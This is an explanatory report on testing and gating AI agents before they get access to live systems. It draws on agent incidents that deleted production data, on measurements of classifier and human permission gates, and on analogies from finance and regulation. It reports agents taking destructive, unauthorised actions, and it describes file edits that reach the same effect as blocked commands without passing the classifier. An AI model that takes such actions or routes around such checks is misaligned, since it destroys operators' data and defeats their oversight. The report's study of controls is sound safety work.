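Protected backups reduce the loss after a deletion. Crane says that Railway kept PocketOS's backups in the same volume as the data, so a single command deleted both. He restored a three-month-old copy. The next morning, customers arrived to collect rental cars, and the staff had no record of their bookings.

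Railway later recovered the data. Abdelwahab says Railway keeps separate disaster backups at another site, and that the command had made the customer's own backups look unavailable. But more than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell Crane whether recovery was possible. The ticket company should therefore time a full restore before it relies on one, because a two-day restore would leave it without bookings for two days.

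Making an action reversible can protect many customers at once. At the time of the accident, Railway's website gave users 48 hours to undo a deletion, but its API deleted data immediately. Railway has since added the same delay to the API, which protects all its customers from this mistake, whether an agent, a script or an engineer makes it. However, a delay on deleting a whole volume doesn't help when an agent empties a table inside a running database, as in the Replit case.

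A canary release would have helped less in these accidents. Starting with a few systems limits how many are at risk, but it doesn't protect a company whose bookings are all in one database. Amazon stresses that the Kiro outage affected only one region. Quinn replies that this region provided the whole Cost Explorer service for customers in AWS's mainland China section. Canary releases are better at catching frequent mistakes, which show up within the first few tasks, and flaws that would otherwise affect thousands of machines at once.

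The remaining control is to have a person approve each risky action. A careful reviewer would probably have refused to let Kiro delete a production environment. The PocketOS command was harder to judge, because it identified the volume by a string of letters and numbers and didn't mention production. A useful approval request would have named the database and its customers.

### How often people stop a dangerous command

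Anthropic's Claude Code used to prompt users for permission before many actions. Its newer "auto mode" sends these actions to a classifier, a model that blocks those it classifies as destructive, irreversible or outside the user's environment. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment comparing the classifier with people.

An outside research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them, but not what the study measured. Once in each session, the text of a permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it.

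The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The published counts also give the overlap:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Person refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring approval from both the classifier and a person would have stopped 943 commands (89.6%), only about half a percentage point more than the classifier alone. People caught 5% of the commands the classifier missed, compared with 15% of those it blocked, so the commands that got past the classifier were also harder for people to spot.

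Tiredness or habit seems to explain part of the human result. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. The classifier's rate stayed the same.

The experiment has several limits. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had nothing to lose, so an engineer with a live database might pay more attention. The commands were also clearly dangerous, whereas the PocketOS command was dangerous because of what the volume contained. And Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless commands the classifier blocked in this experiment, which matters because a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%.

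Anthropic also has an interest in the result. It built the classifier, paid for the study and published it in the announcement that made auto mode the default. It advertises that business users who adopt the mode submit about 25% more code changes. According to the programmer Simon Willison, Anthropic's Cat Wu said publicly before the results came out that auto mode was far safer than the average human reviewer for the main risks. Still, people would have had to stop more than six times as many commands to match the classifier, so it would probably have outperformed more attentive reviewers too, at least on commands this obvious.

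Anthropic supports the experiment with data from real use. Users approve 97% of permission requests, though most of these requests are probably harmless. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety system had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode involved serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a production database.

This second comparison is weaker because users chose their own mode and another model graded the harm. It also leaves out how often each kind of session gets flagged. If the system flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto mode sessions, the overall rates of serious harm would be 0.063% and 0.072%, and auto mode would look slightly worse.

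In April 2026, *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent test, found that auto mode gave much less protection on ambiguous work. It used 128 infrastructure tasks in which the goal was clear but the level of risk or the permitted targets were not. The agent made 253 changes, and auto mode let through 81% of those it should have blocked.

Part of the reason was that 36.8% of the changes never reached the classifier. They were edits to files inside the project, which auto mode allowed without a check, and an agent could use them to get the same effect as a blocked command. Among the 160 changes it examined, the classifier missed 70.3% of the ones it should have blocked and blocked 31.9% of the acceptable ones.

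The 81% and the experiment's 11% were measured on different work, and an operator can't take either as the miss rate for its own agent. According to *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026), an earlier Anthropic figure of 17% came from only 52 selected actions, so its uncertainty range is about 9% to 30%. Anthropic has since strengthened the classifier, after Apollo Research attacked it for two weeks and reported the weaknesses. Its miss rate on Apollo's synthetic attacks fell from 12% to 7%.

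The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) reports that auto mode has become the default on every Claude Code plan, so the remaining gaps now affect more users.

Despite the 13.6% result, Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. People may do better with a few important decisions than with a stream of small ones. Claude Code users reject 39% of its plans, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. They may reject plans for reasons other than danger, but they are evidently reading them. The ticket company could let a classifier handle routine commands and keep human approval for the few actions that would destroy bookings.

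### What a gate adds

Some actions can't be undone, even with good backups. If the ticket agent wrongly emails 10,000 passengers that their train is cancelled, the company can apologise but can't unsend the message. Permissions don't solve this if sending such emails is part of the agent's job. The company can require approval for each mass email, but it still has good reason to test beforehand how often the agent sends a wrong one.

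A gate also reduces how often the run-time controls have to work. The number of harmful actions that get through is roughly:

tasks × attempts per task × share of attempts that the controls miss

Suppose the ticket agent attempts 10 harmful actions in 1,000 tasks. About one gets through if the controls miss 11% of them, and about eight if they miss 81%. An agent that made only two attempts over the same tasks would cut both numbers by 80%, provided its attempts were no harder to detect.

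Tests can find differences this large between models. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) counts the unauthorised changes that agents make with tools such as email and support tickets. For changes visible to outsiders, the rate was 14.4% for Qwen 3.5 Plus and 2.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Choosing Gemini over Qwen would reduce unauthorised changes about as much as cutting a classifier's miss rate from 11% to 2%. The rates depend on what the test counts as authorised, but the models still differed widely under each of the four definitions tried.

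Permissions, backups and monitors need testing as well. Before these accidents and experiments, the Amazon engineer's role, Crane's token, Railway's backups and Anthropic's classifier all had weaknesses that their users could easily have overlooked. The ticket company's gate could require its engineers to do four things:

- list every credential that the agent can find on its machine, and try a forbidden action with each one in staging
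- delete the staging database and time how long it takes to restore
- give the monitor ambiguous commands as well as obviously dangerous ones
- attempt the same forbidden change by another route, such as a file edit

Most of these checks take little work. An access rule should give the same answer every time, so one attempt can reveal a mistake that would take thousands of agent runs to find by chance. Testers can then focus the stress test on what the agent can still damage.

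In the table below, "yes" means that the control would have prevented the damage or repaired it if it had worked as intended.

| Control | Cost Explorer (Kiro) | PocketOS | Replit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stress test before access | Perhaps, if it used the engineer's real role and counted a rebuild as a failure | Perhaps, if it included a stray token and somebody applied it to a staging agent | Perhaps, if it included a freeze and a tempting fix |
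| Narrow permissions | Yes, a role that couldn't delete the environment | Yes, a token that couldn't delete volumes | Yes, read-only access during the freeze |
| Protected backup | No, though it might have shortened the outage | Yes, but only after a long delay | Yes, apart from any records newer than the backup |
| Delayed deletion | Perhaps, if it covered the whole environment | Yes, and Railway has since added it | Only if it covered tables inside the database |
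| Canary release | Little, since the outage was already limited to one region | No, there was one production database | No, if there was one production database |
| Human approval of the action | Yes, if the reviewer read the request | Perhaps, because the command didn't mention production | Yes, if the reviewer read the request |
| Automatic classifier | Probably, if the command was clearly destructive | Uncertain, because the target was ambiguous | Probably, if it knew about the freeze |

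## What do older release gates in finance and software show?

Trading firms let programs buy and sell on live markets without a person approving each order. European Union law requires the firms to test these programs before deploying them and to limit what they can do while they run.

### The EU rules for trading programs

*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* requires a firm to have a clear testing method before it deploys or substantially updates a trading algorithm. The method has to ensure that the algorithm doesn't behave in unintended ways, keeps working in stressed markets, and can be switched off if necessary. The firm must run these tests in an environment separate from production. A person chosen by senior management then authorises the deployment.

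Algorithms that only suggest trades for a human to place are exempt from most of these requirements. The ticket company could make the same distinction between an agent that proposes a restart and one that performs it.

| EU requirement | Number in the regulation | Possible equivalent for the ticket agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Yearly stress test | Twice the highest message count and twice the highest trading volume of the past six months | Twice as many simultaneous alerts as on the worst night of the past six months |
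| Real-time alerts | Within five seconds of the event | A warning within five seconds of an out-of-scope command |
| Limit on repeated trades | The firm chooses the number, after which the system stops until a designated employee turns it back on | A stop after three restarts of the same service |
| Limits set before deployment | The firm chooses caps on orders, positions, financial instruments and trading venues | Caps on commands per hour and on the services the agent may change |
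| Kill function | Immediate cancellation of any or all unexecuted orders | Cancellation of every command that hasn't run yet |

The regulation sets the load for the stress test, but the firm designs the test and decides what counts as withstanding it. As a check, the firm's risk managers write a yearly validation report, which internal auditors examine and senior management approves. A firm that buys its software remains fully responsible for meeting the rules. By the same principle, the ticket company couldn't blame its agent's vendor if the stress test was never run.

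Firms can override a blocked order, but only for a specific trade, temporarily and in exceptional circumstances. Risk managers have to verify the exception, and a designated person has to authorise it. This exception is much narrower than letting a blocked agent work for a whole holiday weekend.

### How Knight Capital lost $460 million

In 2012, a program at the US broker Knight Capital caused enormous damage even though its new code worked. The account below comes from *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

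Knight was preparing its order-routing system for a new trading programme that started on 1 August. The router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the market. It still contained a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005 Knight had moved the counter Power Peg used to detect when an order was complete, and hadn't retested the function afterwards. The new code was meant to replace Power Peg and reused the setting that had once switched it on.

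From 27 July, Knight installed the new code on a few servers at a time. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and no second person checked. When trading opened on 1 August, seven servers worked correctly, but the eighth ran Power Peg, which kept sending orders because its check for when to stop no longer worked. In 45 minutes, 212 customer orders turned into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight lost over $460 million getting out of the unwanted positions.

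Before the market opened, one of Knight's internal systems sent staff 97 emails containing the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed the emails as alerts, and staff didn't act on them.

Then a rollback made the problem worse. Staff removed the new code from the seven healthy servers, so incoming orders activated the old function there too. The ticket company should therefore rehearse rollbacks with the inputs the system would receive during a real one.

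Knight installed the code in stages, which resembles a canary release. This didn't catch the mistake because the servers wouldn't receive the orders that would have revealed it until the new programme started. A canary release only tests functions that the live traffic uses.

The new code would probably have passed a stress test, since it worked wherever Knight installed it. The SEC points to much simpler measures, such as having a second person check the installation. Knight also had a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted positions collected, but it hadn't connected the limit to the router, so trading continued after the account exceeded it. A throttle like the one in the later EU rules might have stopped the router early.

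The lesson for agents is to check what is actually running in production, including permissions and leftover code, and to connect every limit to something that can stop the system. This matters more when a system can do damage quickly. OpenAI gives its staff 30 minutes to decide whether an alarm about an agent is false. Knight, at its average rate, would have lost about $307 million in that time.

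Before the SEC's market access rule took effect in 2011, Knight Capital's compliance staff listed the firm's controls, confirmed that they worked as intended, and concluded that Knight met the rule. They didn't consider what would happen if its order router malfunctioned. In October 2011, Knight lost $7.5 million because test data had been left in a live system. It made changes to prevent that mistake from recurring but didn't review its wider controls against erroneous orders. According to the SEC (2013), Knight later paid $12 million in the first case brought under the rule.

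Trading programs and AI agents can both do a lot of damage before a person understands the problem. But a trading program has only a few kinds of output. Every order has a price, a size and a value, so simple numerical limits can block most disastrous orders. The ticket agent can write thousands of different commands, and the most destructive may be short and look ordinary.

Doubling the load is also a better test for a trading system than for an agent, because an agent can handle the extra load and still misread an instruction.

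### From a failed bank to a larger buffer

Bank regulators have also had to decide what a gate should do when a result is neither clearly good nor clearly bad. US authorities first stress-tested large banks in 2009, during the financial crisis. They estimated how much 19 institutions would lose in a deep recession and required ten of them to raise a total of $75 billion. *Preserving the Dynamism and Credibility of Stress Testing* (Barr, 2025) describes how the tests developed from there. Michael Barr worked at the US Treasury in 2009 and is now a governor of the Federal Reserve (the Fed), the US central bank.

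From 2011, the Fed reviewed banks' capital plans every year. A bank could fail by having too little capital to absorb the projected losses or by planning its capital badly, and the Fed could then object to its plan and restrict its payments to shareholders. Banks complained that the judgement of their planning was subjective and that the whole process was unpredictable.

In 2020 the Fed replaced this with a requirement that varies with the result, called the stress capital buffer. The test projects how far a bank's capital ratio (its common equity as a share of its risk-weighted assets) would fall in a severe recession. The buffer is then:

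starting capital ratio − lowest projected ratio + four quarters of planned dividends

The dividends are also a percentage of risk-weighted assets, and the buffer can't be lower than 2.5%. Suppose a bank's ratio would fall from 12% to 9.2%, and it plans dividends worth 0.6%. Its buffer is 2.8% + 0.6% = 3.4%. If the ratio would fall only to 10.8%, the formula gives 1.8%, so the 2.5% minimum applies.

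The ticket company could use a similar scale. An agent that made no mistakes in 300 trials might be allowed to restart services by itself, while one that restarted the wrong service twice might need approval for each restart. This avoids treating agents just above and just below the threshold very differently.

However, capital can absorb losses from almost any cause, while each control on an agent covers only some kinds of failure. Requiring approval for restarts, for example, doesn't stop an agent from deleting a database. A sliding scale of controls therefore suits mistakes that the company can tolerate and repair, but actions that could cause irreversible damage still need a hard block.

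Barr also sees a drawback to the change. Once a formula turned the test result directly into a requirement, the Fed had less freedom to consider each bank's circumstances. The link also gave banks a legal argument for being shown how the test worked.

### Should banks know the test in advance?

Banks already knew quite a lot about the Fed's stress tests. The Fed published a description of its models every year and gave banks the year's scenario by 15 February. But it withheld the full details of the models, which estimate each bank's losses under a scenario, and didn't ask for public comment on the scenarios.

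In December 2024 bank trade associations sued the Fed, arguing that its stress test process was opaque and that it should publish draft models and scenarios for public comment. The Fed had already been preparing to open up the process, and on 24 October 2025 it issued two proposals, according to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell (2025). The Federal Reserve's *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models* (2025) would have the Fed publish complete documentation of the models each year and invite comment on major changes to them and on every new scenario. The other proposal put the 2026 scenarios out for comment.

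In a statement from the Federal Reserve (2025), Michelle Bowman, its vice chair for supervision, defended the change as a necessary improvement to due process and transparency. According to the proposal, a bank that understands how the test treats each line of business can plan its capital further ahead, and may then be able to lend more.

Barr voted against the proposals to make the stress test more transparent. In *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability*, Barr (2025) warns that the test could give "illusory comfort". He gave the detailed argument in a speech a month earlier, comparing such transparency to handing out exam questions in advance.

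His best evidence is a trick that some banks had already used. In the late 2010s they bought "macro hedges", short-term contracts that would pay out in a deep recession like the one in the test. The contracts were cheap because investors thought such a recession very unlikely. They reduced some banks' projected losses by billions of dollars but improved the banks' safety much less, because in a real downturn the banks would have had to keep renewing them at prohibitive prices.

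Barr also expects public comments to weaken the test. A bank has a reason to object when a model overestimates its losses, but no reason to mention an underestimate. If the Fed corrects only the errors that banks report, the requirements fall each time, even if every correction is justified.

The same thing could easily happen to the ticket company. Suppose an agent passes 90 of 100 staged incidents, and its vendor shows that three of the ten failures were unfair. Removing those three raises the score to 90 out of 97, or 93%. But if the grader also missed a side effect in three of the passes, the score should be 87 out of 97, or 90%. The vendor has no reason to look for wrongly graded passes, so the company should check a sample of passes whenever it reviews disputed failures.

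Randal Quarles, an earlier vice chair, had a reasonable reply to the worry about gaming. He accepted in 2018 that some banks would use more information to make trades that improved their results without reducing their risk. But he thought supervisors could guard against this through regular examinations, as quoted by GARP (2026), an association of risk managers. Barr's own example partly supports him, since supervisors did eventually deal with the macro hedges. However, they had to find the trick after banks had started using it, and full disclosure would make new tricks easier to design.

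Barr also objects that a test open to comment becomes slow to change. He cites the tests of the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which became formulaic before the 2008 crisis and missed the companies' growing risks. A similar delay soon followed when the Federal Reserve (2026) voted in February to keep banks' existing buffers until 2027, when it could use models that took public comments into account. Barr (2026), in *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension and Final 2026 Stress Test*, dissented because this froze the buffers at outdated levels.

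The Federal Reserve (2026) still ran the 2026 test and announced in June that all 32 banks had stayed above their minimum capital requirements, despite $708 billion in projected loan losses. The result didn't change any bank's requirement, so that year the test informed the public but didn't act as a gate.

The Fed adopted its final stress test rules on 30 September 2026. The vote was six to one, according to Campbell (2026) in *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*. The rules are largely the same as the proposals, according to the Brazilian news report *BC dos EUA encerra alterações para elevar transparência e responsabilidade* (TNOnline). The Fed will ask for comments on scenarios and major model changes every year. From 2028, if a bank took both of the last two tests, the Fed will base that bank's capital buffer on the average of the two results.

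The Fed expects its changes to roughly halve the yearly swings in requirements. Averaging each year's result with the previous year's could do this alone. Consecutive averages share one result, so they differ by half the gap between this year's result and the one from two years ago. If the results vary independently, the typical change is half as large as before.

For an agent, averaging would be risky, because the two results would usually belong to different versions.

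The dispute suggests that a company should publish its rules but keep the test incidents secret. The ticket company owes its agent no due process, but the vendor can't fix the agent without knowing why it failed. The company could tell the vendor the types of fault, the grading rules and the hard blocks, then release the details of some incidents after each test and replace them with new ones. If the next version solves 98% of the released incidents and only 85% of the new ones, the lower figure is the better guide to how it will perform in production.

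The case for secrecy differs a little between banks and agents. The Fed calculates its results with equations, so a bank that knows them can work out how each asset affects its buffer. An agent's behaviour has no such formula, but its developer can train it on known incidents. An operator such as the ticket company can also compare test results with production within weeks, while the Fed may wait many years to find out whether its test was too easy, because severe recessions are rare.

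### Does outside approval make software changes safer?

Many companies require someone outside the development team, often a committee called a change advisory board, to approve software changes before they go live. The best-known evidence on this practice comes from DORA (DevOps Research and Assessment), a research programme now part of Google. Nicole Forsgren, Jez Humble and Gene Kim describe its early surveys in their 2018 book *Accelerate*.

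A survey run between 2014 and 2017 collected about 23,000 responses from people at more than 2,000 organisations. It asked whether an outside body approved all changes, whether it approved only high-risk ones, whether teams reviewed each other's work, or whether there was no approval process. Respondents also reported how often they deployed, how long a change took to reach production, how quickly they restored service after a failure, and what share of their changes failed.

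Teams that needed outside approval were slower on the first three measures, and their changes failed about as often as everyone else's. Requiring approval only for high-risk changes did not correlate with overall performance. Forsgren, Humble and Kim concluded that outside approval was worse than having no approval process. DORA's 2019 report, based on about 1,000 new responses, again found no evidence that formal outside approval lowered failure rates. Organisations that required it for significant changes were 2.6 times as likely to be low performers.

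The finding on speed is easy to believe. If a board meets once a week, a finished change waits three and a half days on average. Teams may then release several changes together, which makes it harder to find the one that caused a failure.

The finding on failures is weaker evidence, because companies with fragile systems may be the ones that set up boards. Suppose boards cut the failure rate for changes to fragile systems from 20% to 10%, and changes to sturdy systems fail 10% of the time without a board. If only companies with fragile systems have boards, a survey would find a 10% failure rate both with and without boards, and therefore no correlation. The respondents also volunteered and estimated their own performance, so the survey can't rule out other differences between the groups. An experiment that assigned outside approval at random would be much more convincing.

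A committee that approves an agent after reading a report is the closest match to a change advisory board, because both may know little about the system and see only a summary. Amazon's reported sign-off rule is a less certain match, since a senior engineer on the same team is closer to a peer reviewer.

A stress test is a different kind of gate because it examines the agent's behaviour directly. *Accelerate* recommends automated tests as part of fast delivery, so its results are not evidence against them. Delay also matters less for permissions, because they change less often than software. The ticket company might give its agent a new permission only a few times a year, while a team that releases software every day loses a lot by waiting for a weekly meeting.

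The practical lesson is to measure what an approval step achieves. The ticket company could record each time its committee stops an agent that passed the automated tests, and why. If the committee has found nothing after two years, the company might replace it with one engineer who knows the booking system.

### The validator that passed CrowdStrike's update

On 19 July 2024 an update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. Airlines cancelled flights and hospitals postponed appointments. The faulty update had passed the Content Validator, CrowdStrike's automatic gate for such updates.

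CrowdStrike explained the error in a root cause analysis the following month. The update contained only patterns of suspicious activity for CrowdStrike's software to look for, with no new program code. Patterns of this type had 21 fields, but the software on customers' computers supplied only 20 values to compare them with. Earlier patterns accepted anything in the 21st field, so the mismatch had no effect. One of the July patterns was the first to require a particular value there. When the software looked for the missing value, it read beyond the end of its list. Because the software ran in the core of Windows, the error crashed the whole computer.

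The validator didn't catch this because it was also built on the assumption that there would be 21 values. It checked the update against an incorrect description of the software instead of running the update on the software itself.

CrowdStrike had stress-tested the new type of pattern in a staging environment in March and then released four patterns without trouble. In its preliminary review, the company says it put the July patterns into production because of the March test, those releases and its trust in the validator. But neither the test nor the four releases included a pattern that used the 21st field.

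A company can guard against this by testing the gate with inputs that should fail. The gate's builders should also avoid copying assumptions from the system it checks. Suppose the ticket agent works from a list of services that leaves out payroll by mistake. If the grader uses the same list to look for side effects, the agent can break payroll and still pass. A grader that compares the whole staging environment before and after the agent runs would catch the damage.

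CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many of the crashed computers needed manual repair. The company had sent this kind of update to all customers at once. It later corrected the validator, added a check for missing values to the software, began releasing these updates in stages and gave customers more control over when they receive them.

A staged release would have revealed this fault on a few test machines, because it appeared almost immediately on computers that loaded the update. An agent's faults can be much rarer, so a staged release is more likely to miss them.

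## Who sets the threshold, and who can override it?

Every gate requires someone to decide how many failures are too many, whether the agent exceeded that number, and what to do if it did. EU law divides these decisions among several people for trading programs, but the company that wants to deploy an AI agent often makes all three.

### Five candidates

| Who could set the threshold | What it knows | What it gains from a pass | Whom it answers to |
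| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model developer | How it trained the model and how the model behaves across many tests | Sales, and a lead over competitors | Investors, its board and customers |
| Operator | Its own systems, permissions and backups, and so the blast radius | Cheaper and faster repairs | Owners, customers and any sector regulator |
| Independent evaluator | Test methods, and results from other companies' models | A fee, and perhaps repeat business | The client that hired it, and sometimes a state agency |
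| Sector regulator | Past accidents across the whole industry | Little, though it gets the blame after an accident | The government and the courts |
| Legislature | How much risk the public will accept | Little directly, though growth is popular | Voters |

The developer can study the model's reasoning, run tens of thousands of trials and fix a fault for all its customers at once. But it is also judging its own product. OpenAI both defined "Critical" hacking ability and judged GPT-6 Astra's safeguards good enough for release, so an outsider can't tell whether the company set a strict standard or adjusted it to fit the model.

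The operator knows how much damage each kind of mistake would do. But an operator with ten engineers probably can't design a good test for rare failures, and it may have already promised its managers the savings from deploying the agent.

An independent evaluator doesn't sell the model or run the systems that could fail, but it can test only what the client lets it see. Apollo Research, for example, had only three days with Astra. Being good at measuring risk also doesn't give an evaluator the right to decide how much risk other people should bear.

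A sector regulator has authority over the threshold within its industry and can impose the same minimum on every competitor, so that no company loses business by being careful. But regulators tend to get blamed for accidents and not for useful products that never appeared, which gives them a reason to accept a threshold that blocks too many safe agents.

The legislature has the best claim to decide what risks citizens must accept, but it is the least able to set a numerical threshold. A statute that allowed three scope violations in 300 trials would soon be out of date, because the agents and the tests change every few months. Lawmakers can instead require a threshold and specify who sets it.

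### Who pays for a mistake

The developer knows the model, and the operator knows how far a failure could spread. But much of the loss can fall on people who deal with neither, which affects the threshold that the developer and the operator would each choose.

Suppose an agent would save a power-grid operator $2 million a year, but its worst possible mistake is a blackout that costs the operator $20 million and everyone else $2 billion. If the operator counts only its own loss, the agent is worth deploying as long as the yearly chance of a blackout is below 2/20, or 10%. If it counts everyone's loss, the limit is 2/2,020, or about 1 in 1,000. A rational operator that counts only its own loss would therefore accept a risk about 100 times too high.

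The developer's incentives may be weaker still. If its contract pays $200,000 and caps its liability at that amount, the blackout can cost it no more than its fee, apart from the damage to its reputation.

Making the operator pay for the whole loss would help, but only up to the point where it goes bankrupt. An operator with $500 million in assets can't lose more than that, so its limit would be 2/500, or 0.4%, which is still four times too high. Insurance could close part of the gap if the insurer reviewed the agent's test results before setting the premium.

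Authority to set thresholds could depend on who bears the loss. The operator can set thresholds for failures that hurt only itself, such as slow repairs. For failures that could hurt outsiders, a regulator should set a minimum that the operator may raise but not lower. The developer can set a further minimum for everything it sells, and independent evaluators can do the measuring.

Several gates in a row also block more acceptable agents. If three organisations each wrongly block 10% of acceptable agents, and their errors are independent, together they block about 27%. It makes sense for each organisation to test what it knows best and accept the others' results for the rest.

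### Who can say no inside a company

Under OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework, the Safety Advisory Group can only make recommendations. The chief executive, or someone he appoints, decides whether to deploy and may accept the remaining risk. The board can reverse that decision.

In 2025, Anthropic's policy gave the decision to the chief executive and a "Responsible Scaling Officer". Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework requires a corporate governance body to approve the safety case before general release of a model that has reached one of the framework's critical capability levels.

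Executives can reasonably be given the last word because they answer for the whole company, and a safety team that bore none of the losses from delay might block too many deployments. But a chief executive also answers for revenue, and the losses from a delay are much easier to see than the harm from passing an unsafe agent.

Suppose a failed test would delay a launch by a week and cost $500,000, and overriding it adds a 1 in 1,000 chance of a $1 billion accident. The override saves $500,000 but adds an expected loss of $1 million, so it is a bad decision. Yet 999 times out of 1,000 nothing goes wrong, and the executive who approved it appears to have been right. After a few overrides like this, a company can come to believe that its threshold is too strict.

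Launch dates also shorten the tests. In 2024 the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had compressed safety testing of its GPT-4o model into about a week to meet a launch date. Employees said the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe. OpenAI denied cutting corners.

The 2025 Preparedness Framework also lets OpenAI relax its requirements if another developer releases a highly capable model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risk has changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. The public announcement is the most useful condition because it lets competitors and customers check the claim, while OpenAI itself judges whether the other two are met.

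An operator can write a simpler rule. The person who approves an override shouldn't be the person responsible for the launch, and the company should record:

- which test the agent failed, and by how much
- who approved the override, and who objected
- which permissions and systems it covers
- what extra controls apply
- when it expires

The record also shows how the gate works in practice. If the ticket company overrides six of its first eight failures, the gate has become mostly advisory. If those six agents then perform as well as those that passed, the threshold may be too strict.

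Stopping an agent that passed should be much easier than deploying one that failed. In the 2026 Singapore Consensus, Bengio and colleagues recommend that people be able to pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's work at any point, through controls the agent can't tamper with. They also point out that halting an agent leaves its changes in place, so whoever controls the system it runs on has to undo them. At the ticket company, any on-call engineer should be able to stop the agent without asking the head of operations.

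### What EU law requires

The EU AI Act comes closest to requiring AI systems to pass a stress test before deployment. Before a provider puts a high-risk system on the market or into service, Article 9 requires it to test the system "against prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the system's purpose. The Act doesn't set numerical thresholds, so the provider must choose them before the test.

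The high-risk list covers AI that serves as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. The Act's introductory text gives the examples of systems that monitor water pressure and fire alarm controls in cloud computing centres. An agent that repairs a ticket website is very unlikely to count. An agent at an electricity company counts only if it has a safety role, so one that fixes the billing system probably doesn't.

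For critical infrastructure, the provider checks its own compliance, and no outside body has to approve the system first. National authorities can later order the provider to correct or withdraw the system.

The Act also lets a national authority temporarily allow a company to use a high-risk system before the system's compliance check is complete, for exceptional reasons that include protecting key infrastructure. The company can't grant itself this override.

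A company that wants to test a high-risk system under real conditions before release must follow Article 60, which Bengio and colleagues describe as a formal process with registration, participants' consent and plans for withdrawal. The article also requires that people can effectively reverse or disregard the system's decisions, which rules out live trials of agent actions that nobody can undo.

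None of these duties applies to high-risk systems yet. They were due to apply in August 2026, but a package of amendments that entered into force on 27 July postponed them (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). The new dates are 2 December 2027 for the uses on the high-risk list, including critical infrastructure, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. A system already in use by its date comes under the rules only if its design later changes significantly. An electricity company that deploys an agent in November 2027 could avoid the test requirement for years, though the exemption might not last long if the agent gets a new model every few months.

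### What American states require

California passed two laws on AI auditing in September 2026, but neither requires anyone to use an auditor. According to the text in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), a state agency must set criteria by 1 January 2028 for "independent verification organizations", which are auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. The law expressly does not require an audit as a condition of developing, deploying or operating an AI system.

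The companion law, recorded in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), creates a register of AI auditors. CIO Dive reports that the law includes standards for their independence, transparency and integrity. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote in its analysis of the bill's 2025 version that it "neither mandates audits nor prescribes how audits are to be carried out".

Under SB 813, an evaluator may accept a normal fee from the company it assesses, but the fee can't depend on the result. This removes the most direct incentive to pass an agent. Evaluators still have a reason to be lenient, because a company that gets a bad report can hire someone else next year. The agency could reduce this problem by asking evaluators to disclose how often clients leave after failing an assessment.

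Earlier drafts of SB 813 would have given companies a much stronger reason to seek approval. In one, a developer that was sued for injury or property damage could have defended itself by showing that an approved organisation had certified its model. A later draft reduced this to a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, which the injured person could try to disprove. Under the final law, a court may treat an audit as relevant but not conclusive evidence.

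A certificate that let companies win lawsuits would have encouraged more of them to get tested, but also to look for the most lenient tester. Under the weaker rule, both lenient and honest certificates are worth less. An organisation called Fathom sponsored the bill. AI safety groups supported it and technology trade associations opposed it, according to another analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

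Lawmakers also changed what the auditors examine. A draft defined an audit as a check on whether an AI system meets minimum requirements for safety, efficacy, reliability or security. The final law refers instead to a company's internal controls and processes. An auditor could therefore confirm that the ticket company runs its stress tests properly without judging how well the agent did.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires the largest labs to publish a safety framework, including the thresholds they use to identify catastrophic risks, but each lab picks its own thresholds.

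New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar. It requires large developers to publish their safety practices and report serious incidents within 72 hours. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 would also have banned a developer from deploying a model if doing so created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The ban had no numerical threshold, so courts would have had to decide what was unreasonable, but it was the closest an American state came to a hard legal block on deployment. The governor negotiated amendments that removed the ban.

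Among the states that require safety plans and incident reports, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring, singles out Illinois because its SB 315 also requires safety audits. How much such a requirement achieves depends on the standard the auditor uses, since a lab with a lenient policy can pass easily if it is audited only against that policy.

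These state laws mainly concern labs and auditors. None specifies how well an agent must behave before it can change an operator's live systems.

### Rules for industrial control systems

Operators of power grids and factories have more specific guidance. In December 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and partner agencies in several countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. (Operational technology means the computers that control physical equipment, such as pumps and circuit breakers.) The agencies advise operators to test AI away from production first, keep people involved in important decisions, and make sure the equipment can return to a safe state without the AI. They also say language models almost certainly shouldn't make safety decisions in these settings.

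The guidance isn't binding and gives no pass mark. But after an accident, an operator would find it awkward to explain why it had ignored such direct advice.

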